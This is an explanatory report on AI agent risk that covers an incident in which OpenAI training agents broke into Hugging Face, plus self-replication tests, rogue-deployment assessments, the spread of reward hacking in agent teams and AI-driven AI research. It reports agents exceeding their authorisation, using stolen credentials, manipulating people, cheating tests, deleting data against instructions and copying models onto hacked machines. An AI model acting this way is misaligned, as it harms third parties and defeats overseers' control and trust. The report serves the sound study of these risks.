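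LeCun does not think the incidents show dangerous aims. Constantin quotes him as calling them "totally preventable" and saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. Many security specialists agree about the sandboxes. An analyst at WeLiveSecurity, a publication of the security company ESET, calls the affair a human failing and traces it to May, when somebody at OpenAI set agents a training task but forgot to supply a file they needed. Recorded Future argues that a company that removes a model's safeguards should compensate with stricter isolation, live monitoring and automatic cut-offs. OpenAI largely concedes this, admitting that it could have responded sooner to early signals.

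LeCun's other claim, that the agents did what they were asked, is wrong as it stands. They were told to use one particular flaw, and their reasoning shows that they had registered this. So a clear instruction, the remedy that worked in the shutdown tests, failed here. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, was more accurate when he told Scientific American that the model "wasn't malicious; it was just doing what it was optimized to do". OpenAI's training had optimised the model for something other than what OpenAI had asked for, which makes this a case of misalignment.

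Better containment would have stopped the attack but would not have changed what the agents were trying to do, so LeCun and Cotra can both be right about July and still disagree about next year. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect improved security alone to prevent similar incidents, because each new sandbox has to contain agents that are better at hacking. People can share that worry without believing that superintelligence is imminent. Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, also expects more such incidents.

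Others object mainly to the word "rogue". In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody considers it a human metaphor that makes good headlines but hides the real issues. Moody still takes the incidents seriously, and the article's full title links them to researchers' calls for a slowdown. Recorded Future finds no evidence of human-like intent or an independent malicious objective, but it also rejects the description "harmless laboratory accident".

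Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that people who say the AI was only following its instructions have described misalignment without noticing. In the field's most famous thought experiment, an AI is told to make as many paperclips as possible, and it follows that instruction by converting the whole world into paperclips. Alexander expected training on long tasks to instil a general drive to succeed at them, and he regards the attack as a textbook example. He also cites the policy analyst Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a truly rogue one, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that standard the July agents misbehaved but were not rogue, because they reached other companies' computers while the models kept running on OpenAI's systems and stopped when their runs ended.

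Before the investigators' findings appeared, Alexander asked whether such an AI would manipulate Hugging Face's staff if that were the easiest way to reach its goal. The July agents considered something close to this and decided against it, but the agent at the UK AI Security Institute went ahead. Agents' willingness to manipulate people seems to vary between models and situations, which fits neither consistent hostility to people nor reliable respect for them.

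### What would tell the readings apart

Nearly everyone accepts that the agents broke limits they had noticed, that the companies' controls were poor, and that nobody has found evidence of an aim unrelated to the tasks. Three further claims are inferences. LeCun infers that good engineering will contain later agents. Alexander infers that training has given agents a general drive to succeed, and that this drive will grow with more training. The path Cotra describes requires agents to act on aims that last longer than any one task. These claims lead to different predictions, and some evidence already bears on them.

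| Observation | Claim it would support | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents stop once sandboxes and monitoring improve, even as agents get better at hacking | Containment is enough | Too early to tell |
| Agents stop when they learn that an action is unauthorised | Containment and clear instructions are enough | Often true of Opus 4.7; true of Mythos 5 only with unambiguous proof; rarely true of the July agents |
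| Cheating increases with reinforcement learning and falls when developers change the training tasks | Training instils a drive to succeed | Højmark and colleagues found more siding with the grader; Anthropic reduced biased reasoning by adding alignment training |
| Agents continue a project after their tasks end, or hide from people when no score is at stake | Agents have lasting aims | Notes left for successors in July; a workaround for moderators on the German wiki |

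Examining how the models were trained would help most to settle this question. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that outside investigators be able to search a company's training data for similar incidents. For more thorough inquiries, METR wants developers to retrain models with parts of the data removed and see whether the misbehaviour disappears. If removing a few badly designed tasks ended it, the July attack would look like an expensive but fixable fault. If it persisted whatever the developers removed, MIRI's claim that success at long tasks brings stubborn pursuit of goals would be much more credible. Anthropic has looked for a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but has not found one. It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

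The July records show no hidden aims, which is some evidence that the agents had none. Those agents wrote freely about cheating, stolen credentials and their own doubts, so they would probably have mentioned a larger plan if they had one. The same finding for a later model will be weaker evidence if that model has learned to keep such things out of its written reasoning.

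## What scaffolds add, and whether a loose agent could survive

How much harm an agent can do depends on its abilities as well as its aims, and some of those abilities come from the scaffold, the program built around the model. A developer might test a model as a chatbot, find that it can only describe a cyberattack, and release it. Anyone can then write a scaffold that the developer had no chance to test, one that gives the model a command line, a memory and the power to start copies of itself.

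In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues raised this problem about their own tests at ARC Evals, the group that became METR. They warned that the results put no upper limit on a model's risk, because other people might train it further, write better scaffolds or build tools that made the web easier for it to use. They wanted assessors to judge a model by the most powerful agent anyone might make from it.

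The opposite argument is that open scaffolds provide an early warning. If hobbyists run every new model in a loop within days of its release, the public learns what agents can do while they are still too weak to do much damage. If everybody held back, models would keep improving without anyone seeing what they could do as agents, and the first good scaffold would reveal several years of progress at once.

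The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has evidence for both sides. It compares the strongest models in a minimal scaffold with the best agents built by outside developers on a benchmark of software repairs. The gap was widest in late 2024, when better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. New models in the minimal scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agents. Testing a model only in the minimal scaffold would therefore have badly underestimated what people could do with it, but the best public agents already showed what the next generation would be able to do. The gap has since narrowed, perhaps only because the benchmark has become too easy.

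### AutoGPT and ChaosGPT

AutoGPT, a free program released in March 2023, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop in which the model listed subtasks, worked through them and revised the list. Within weeks, an anonymous user set up a version called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons, posted threats on Twitter and asked a second AI agent for help, but that agent refused. The posts alarmed many people, but ChaosGPT made no more progress toward a weapon than anyone could with a search engine.

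People who gave AutoGPT ordinary jobs were mostly disappointed too. One reason is that errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and a single mistake ruins the job, its chance of finishing 50 steps is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

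In practice, a mistake does not always make the whole task fail. An agent that gets 98% of steps right and repairs 90% of its mistakes would finish a 100-step task 82% of the time. Agents in 2023 rarely recovered this way, and some repeated a failed action until someone stopped them.

The agents also lost track of what they were doing. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of actions grew too long, Kinniment and colleagues' scaffold dropped the earliest ones. Information also disappeared when one agent delegated work to another. In one run of more than a hundred actions, an agent had to trick a particular Harvard student, who had agreed to take part, into giving up a password. It asked a subagent to research the student but didn't mention Harvard, so the subagent researched somebody else with the same name, and the agent used the results in its email.

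The experience of 2023 fits the early-warning argument fairly well, since people raised the alarm when agents could do little. But the agents' failures gave no lasting reassurance, because most of them came from the models, and people could put a better model into the same scaffold as soon as one came out.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The argument resumed in early 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant started by the programmer Peter Steinberger. It runs on a user's computer and can act through the user's accounts. Moltbook, a social network where only agents were supposed to post, opened that January. People soon shared screenshots of agents founding a religion and discussing how to keep secrets from humans.

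Those screenshots were poor evidence of what agents do by themselves. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), a study that tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, cites reports that an exposed database leaked 1.5 million API keys (credentials that programs use to log in) and let anyone take control of any agent on the site. A post about overthrowing humanity might have come from an agent acting alone, an owner who had told the agent to write it, or a stranger who had taken over the account.

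*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that agents on Moltbook often posted instructions for others to follow, but that other agents were more likely to object to the riskier ones. This is mildly encouraging, although people may have written some of the objections too, and the study did not trace whether any agent carried out the instructions.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses Moltbook and Conway as examples of highly autonomous agents. The problem of authorship also weakens the Moltbook example, but it doesn't affect Conway.

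OpenClaw did cause trouble, but of a more ordinary kind. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that her agent had started deleting her email although she had told it to ask first. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. She explained that her inbox was so large that the software had condensed its record of the conversation and lost her instruction. Agents had lost context in much the same way in 2023, but this one was capable enough for the loss to matter.

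### Accuracy without reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (first released in February 2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues give other examples of capable agents failing in use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. They argue that benchmarks miss such problems because they usually report only how often an agent succeeds.

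Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of attempts at ten jobs in the online shop. The first always completes the same eight jobs and always fails the other two. The second completes every job in four attempts out of five. Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference by repeating each task and calculating

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The first agent scores 1, because p is always 1 or 0. The second scores 0.36. The shop can give the first agent its eight jobs and leave the rest to people, but somebody has to check everything the second one does.

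The team also measured whether agents cope with reworded requests and broken tools, whether they know when they are likely to be wrong, and how much harm their errors do. It tested 15 models released over the 24 months up to mid-2026 on general research questions and simulated customer service. Overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the research questions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Results on harm were more encouraging, since the newest models broke the rules of the customer-service test much less often. The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, so other scaffolds might produce steadier results.

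These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that companies will be slow to let agents work unsupervised. Their team points out that an agent that gets one job in ten wrong may still be useful if people check its work, but would be unacceptable on its own if nobody could predict which jobs it would fail. The findings are much less reassuring about deliberate attacks or runaway agents, because a thousand unreliable agents may need only one success. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents got in even though most of their actions achieved nothing.

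### Agents in groups

Scaffolds now often run several agents together, and two studies from November 2026 suggest that tests of a single agent poorly predict what a group will do.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An agent could submit honest code and fail, or report the fault. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, versus 4% of those that saw only honest work.

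Cheating spread even when it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

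Vaid thinks agents treat acceptance as permission. When lone agents read an extra sentence stating that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Another explanation is that agents found a way in the record to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. Both may be true, since agents also copied rejected cheats, but less often than accepted ones.

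The cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour in networks of 256 agents, but when those agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task. Because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, the results are better evidence about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts.

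Agents in a group can also neglect problems that each would have dealt with alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treating even the minimum number of patients would have brought the average to about $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

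The teams' software missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' software did. The gap in the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7, and only about 1 for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. These results don't establish that teamwork becomes more dangerous as models improve, because Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points, when the task was to build a news recommender without spreading misinformation.

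Much of the trouble with the sepsis software came from diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to somebody else. Each agent built its own part, and the teams were less likely to test the whole system, notice that it was missing sick patients and try to repair it. Differences in those three behaviours accounted for 84% of the safety gap, but they explained the recommender results less well.

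Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and chose tasks on which earlier work had already found a gap, so teams may do better with other models or tasks.

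Both studies support the worry that a model which behaves well alone may not do so inside a scaffold. The remedies also support people who trust ordinary engineering, because a warning or a clear assignment of responsibility fixed much of the problem without any change to the model. But whoever builds the scaffold has to include those measures, and may not know or care about them.

### Could an escaped agent keep running?

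An agent that got loose would need computers to run on. Autonomous replication means that an agent copies itself to new computers and pays for or seizes the resources it needs to keep running. Kinniment and colleagues broke this down into making money, obtaining computing power, installing itself on new systems, and recognising when a plan has failed. They assumed the agent already had access to its own weights, since somebody might leak or steal them.

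In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents, built on GPT-4 and Claude, on 12 tasks that the researchers considered easier than self-replication. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a set of files. The researchers judged them far from able to replicate, but did not rule out that the next generation could.

The UK AI Security Institute later tested similar skills, including buying computing power and passing the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing a copy and keeping it running. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete every stage in sequence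 without anyone noticing. Long sequences were also a problem in *SOCK*, a benchmark for self-replication, where Raizada and Chavarria (2025) found that losing context was a significant obstacle.

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". Agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete key steps of replication, such as passing identity checks to rent cloud computers. Loss of control would also require several abilities to work together for long periods in the real world. This was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, but the report's chart of replication skills covered GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the newer of which was almost a year old. In September, after the July attack, the Korea Times was still citing the conclusion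 as a description of current systems.

In May 2026, Palisade Research, the group behind the shutdown tests, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026). Its researchers told agents to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% between August 2025 and March 2026. These rates exclude refusals, which were common for some models. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 times.

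The Claude and GPT agents copied an openly available model instead of themselves because they had no access to their own weights. Open models copied themselves, and the best succeeded in 33% of attempts. In one demonstration, an open model spread from one machine to three others across three continents in less than three hours. Each copy attacked the next machine without human help.

Palisade had built the targets to be easy, each with one known type of flaw and no defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks the world is rapidly approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

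July's events partly answer O'Reilly's objection, because OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, that was not expecting them. But the break-in doesn't show that the agents could have survived there, since Hugging Face locked them out within days and the agents had not moved their models to its machines.

Whether a population of agents grows depends on how many new copies each one makes before somebody removes it. If each agent gets ten attempts to copy itself, a 6% success rate produces 0.6 new copies on average, and the population dies out. At 33%, each agent makes 3.3 copies, and the population grows until it runs short of suitable computers. Success rates against defended systems would be lower than Palisade's, and nobody knows how many attempts a real agent would get, so laboratory success rates alone can't settle Ladish's prediction.

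An AI model also has far fewer suitable computers to run on than an ordinary virus, which can run on almost any laptop. The smallest model that copied itself in Palisade's tests needed a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. If such a chip rents for $2 an hour, each copy has to earn about $1,440 a month or steal computing time from an owner who may notice. The most capable models need more hardware, and their developers guard the weights. The first agents to survive for long outside human control may therefore be weaker open models that somebody set loose on purpose. Refusals would then offer little protection, because anyone with an open model's weights can cheaply remove the training that makes it refuse.

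Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports a 2025 study's argument that an agent's objectives, persistence and access to tools matter far more than whether it can copy itself. That seems right for a single copy, but many copies are harder to dismiss because defenders would have to find and disable every one.

An agent might not need to leave its developer's computers, where the weights and chips already are. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one but could not have made it highly robust against being found and stopped. It expected such deployments to become substantially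 more robust within months.

METR had unusually good access, including to the models' private reasoning, but companies could redact information or withdraw without anyone being told. METR's conclusion also describes agents from before the July attack. OpenAI took at least a week to discover that its own agents were responsible, even though they made little effort to hide from people.

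## Whether AI research by AI will cause rapid gains

The faster agents improve, the sooner they could keep a rogue deployment running, and agents now do some of the work of improving agents. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. Good described such a loop in 1965, and Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about how long each round would take. Researchers have since put the argument into equations, and AI companies have started to publish measurements of their own research.

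A company can improve its AI by using more chips or by writing better software, such as a training method that gets more out of the same chips. Because chip factories take years to build and better software needs only research, the fastest scenarios involve a software intelligence explosion, in which AI-run research keeps speeding up progress without more chips.

### The loop as an equation

Let S be the quality of a company's AI software, measured by how many equally capable AI researchers it could run on its chips. Let R be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. The simplest model of the loop is

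S = R^r

where r is the number of times quality doubles whenever cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, because the easy ideas go first. But after each doubling the company also has twice as many AI researchers. If they do all the work, then

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Suppose r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months. The second needs 1.59 times as much research, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes 79% as long, or a little under five months. The third takes less than four. Because each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before, the total time for any number of doublings stays below 6 ÷ (1 − 0.794), or about 29 months. If r is 0.7, the second doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 35% longer than the first, and each later doubling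 takes 35% longer than the one before.

| Doublings of quality | Total time if r = 1.5 | Total time if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 11 months | 14 months |
| 3 | 15 months | 25 months |
| 5 | 20 months | 59 months |
| 10 | 26 months | almost 27 years |

The dividing line is r = 1, where every doubling takes six months.

The equation predicts infinite improvement after 29 months, which is impossible, so it must fail at some point. Software can get only so much work out of a chip, so r has to fall eventually. The equation also assumes that AI does all the research from the first day, and it allows no time for training runs, which can last for months. Progress could also be faster than the equation predicts, because better software may make each AI researcher smarter as well as making room for more of them. The equation doesn't show how many doublings separate today's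 agents from one that could overpower people. Critics care most that it leaves out the chips researchers need for experiments.

### What r might be

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson and Eth (2025) drew estimates of r from the history of software, comparing how much more efficient a given kind of program became with how much research went into it. The estimates, many of them from the research institute Epoch AI, include about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Davidson and Eth concluded that accelerating progress is a serious possibility once AI can do all the research. In a later paper with Tom Houlden, Davidson used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 89% as long as the last. At 0.4, it takes almost three times as long, so the range includes both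 an explosion and something close to a standstill.

Part of the case for rapid gains doesn't depend on r. Training a leading model takes so many chips that the same chips could run a vast number of copies of it. If the model could replace its developer's researchers, the research workforce might grow a hundredfold almost immediately. Even with r at 0.7, progress would then speed up sharply before slowing.

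The historical estimates may all overstate what research effort alone achieves. While people were improving computer vision, they were also getting more chips to experiment with, which may account for part of the progress.

### When experiments need scarce chips

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, think chips account for much of the progress in AI. Researchers have to test new training methods, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. If a company had a million AIs doing research but no more chips than before, most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested.

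This can reverse the result of the equation. Suppose research depends equally on researchers and chips, so that doubling the researchers with the same chips speeds up research by only 41% (the square root of 2 is 1.41). With r still at 1.5, the next doubling of quality needs 1.59 times as much research at 1.41 times the speed, so it takes 12% longer than the last one instead of 21% less time. If the speed of research depends only on chips, it takes 59% longer. At this value of r, progress accelerates only if each doubling of the AI workforce speeds up research by more than 59%.

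*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well researchers can substitute for chips, using data on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Its first method suggests that researchers substitute for chips easily. Its second accounts for the growing size of leading models, which means each realistic experiment needs more computing power, and suggests that researchers hardly substitute for chips at all. Data from four companies are too limited to show which method is right, and whether AI research by AI would cause runaway progress depends on the answer.

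Davidson replies that better researchers waste fewer experiments because they can choose more promising ones, stop failures early and learn more from small models. Better software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. The extra experiments help a great deal if small ones are informative, but much less if every important test has to use a model as large as the newest one.

For *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on AI in its own research, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. The researchers evidently value the agents highly, and they would give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their computing power, as one would expect if chips were the scarcer input.

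### How METR measures the length of tasks

The best-known evidence on how fast agents are improving is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced it for METR in March 2025, with tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled contractors with about five years' experience first do most of the tasks, and the average of their successful times becomes the task's length. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

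chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

t is the time a person takes, h is the time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts METR's time horizons for the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50% success and an hour and a half for 80%. A logistic curve through those two points has a slope, b, of about 0.67. On that curve, a model would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about 44 seconds. This figure is only an extrapolation, because METR has too few short tasks to measure 99% horizons and doesn't publish them. It still helps to explain how an agent with a 12-hour horizon can do serious damage to someone's inbox.

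People often misread the measure. A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. It doesn't show that an agent can do whatever an experienced employee does in 12 hours, because the contractors were new to each project, as a freelancer would be, and METR's tasks come with clear instructions and answers that can be checked automatically. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

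By this measure, progress has been very fast. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, and Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks two years later. METR began to run out of tasks that were hard enough. Although it had raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026 (METR's announcement of the revision, 2026), its estimate for Opus 4.6 still ranged from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

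Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer tasks for METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. If the trend held for another year, the horizon would grow tenfold, to nearly seven working weeks.

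Models did worse on the report's tasks that call for judgement, although they were improving. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test is much closer to a senior AI researcher's work than fixing a known fault is.

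### How solid is the trend?

The doubling time seems to be more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But if the contractors were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

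Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes a straight line on METR's chart harder to interpret, but the recent gains are no less impressive, because they came on the difficult part of the scale.

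Epoch AI has a broader reservation, similar to Marcus's, that the recent speed-up in progress may not extend beyond programming and mathematics. It found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, where a computer can check the answers.

Ramez Naam thinks METR's benchmark trend badly exaggerates what agents can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the trend with records of agents' work inside OpenAI and Google. The agents could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. The benchmark trend implied tasks 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap arises because the two measures are based on the speed of different people, and an expert who knows a project may be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. Even a tenfold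 difference in speed would leave a gap of about threefold.

Naam also argues that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than forecasts predict, but OpenAI's figures support this less clearly. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The estimate is crude, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. It suggests that agents are far less capable on real research than on METR's tasks, but are improving at a broadly similar pace.

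### The developers who thought they were faster

Agents can complete more tasks without making their users much faster, because people also spend time writing instructions and checking results. In early 2025 METR tested this with 16 experienced programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for years. Each programmer listed real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used the coding tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

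The programmers took 19% longer to finish the jobs when they used AI. They had expected AI to speed them up by 24% and still believed afterwards that it had sped them up by 20%, as IBM Think reports. The result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because the tools were far weaker than today's and the programmers already knew their own code extremely well. It is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much time AI saves them.

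METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no gain. METR thought both probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld the tasks on which it would help most. Their dependence on AI had also made the experiment hard to run.

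### AI in Anthropic's own research

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code. When the company polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI.

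Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a speed-up of 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of four times. The company warns against treating the 52-times result as a gain for real training runs, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

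In a more ambitious experiment, agents had to work out how a weak AI could reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak AI's performance on its own and the strong AI's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

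Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude judge, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are getting better at suggesting what to do when a researcher has gone wrong, but these results don't show that their judgement is better than a researcher's.

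Anthropic argues that progress could accelerate even if AI never acquires good judgement. It says great ideas are rare in AI, and most advances come from making something bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If agents do all of that, each person can direct much more research. OpenAI's experience fits this description. Its staff said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, though one specialist credited an agent with important suggestions, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of OpenAI's figures.

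### Faster coding and faster research

Agents that make a team's coding eight times as fast may speed up its research much less, because coding is only part of the work. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and the rest goes to thinking, meetings and waiting for experiments, these agents would cut coding to 5% of the original project time. The whole project would then take 65% as long, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. Even instant coding would give a speed-up of only about 1.7 times. The parts that don't get faster limit the overall speed-up, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

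At Anthropic, agents began producing code faster than people could review it, and review became the new bottleneck. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, writes in *Import AI 458* that some colleagues have stopped writing code and now spend their time managing and checking Claude's work. Clark thinks people often slow the systems down. A company could remove that delay by checking less, but it would then know less about what its agents had built.

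These limits can change, however. If agents learn to review code reliably, the next slowest part of research becomes the bottleneck. The speed of gains then depends mainly on whether the last bottleneck is human judgement, which better AI might replace, or long experiments on scarce chips, which it can only shorten somewhat.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders got their closest look yet at AI-driven AI research in autumn 2026, when four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the performance of the company's models on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence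 is a combined index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

METR was confident that faster growth in training chips had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). AI mostly helped people and rarely worked on its own. METR also saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in chips, data or ideas over the next 12 months. This is evidence against Erdil and Besiroglu's view, but METR was not confident in the conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the visit.

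The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. If the estimate were right for 55% of the work and the rest had not sped up, the whole company's productivity would only have doubled. Staff may also have exaggerated, as the programmers did in 2025.

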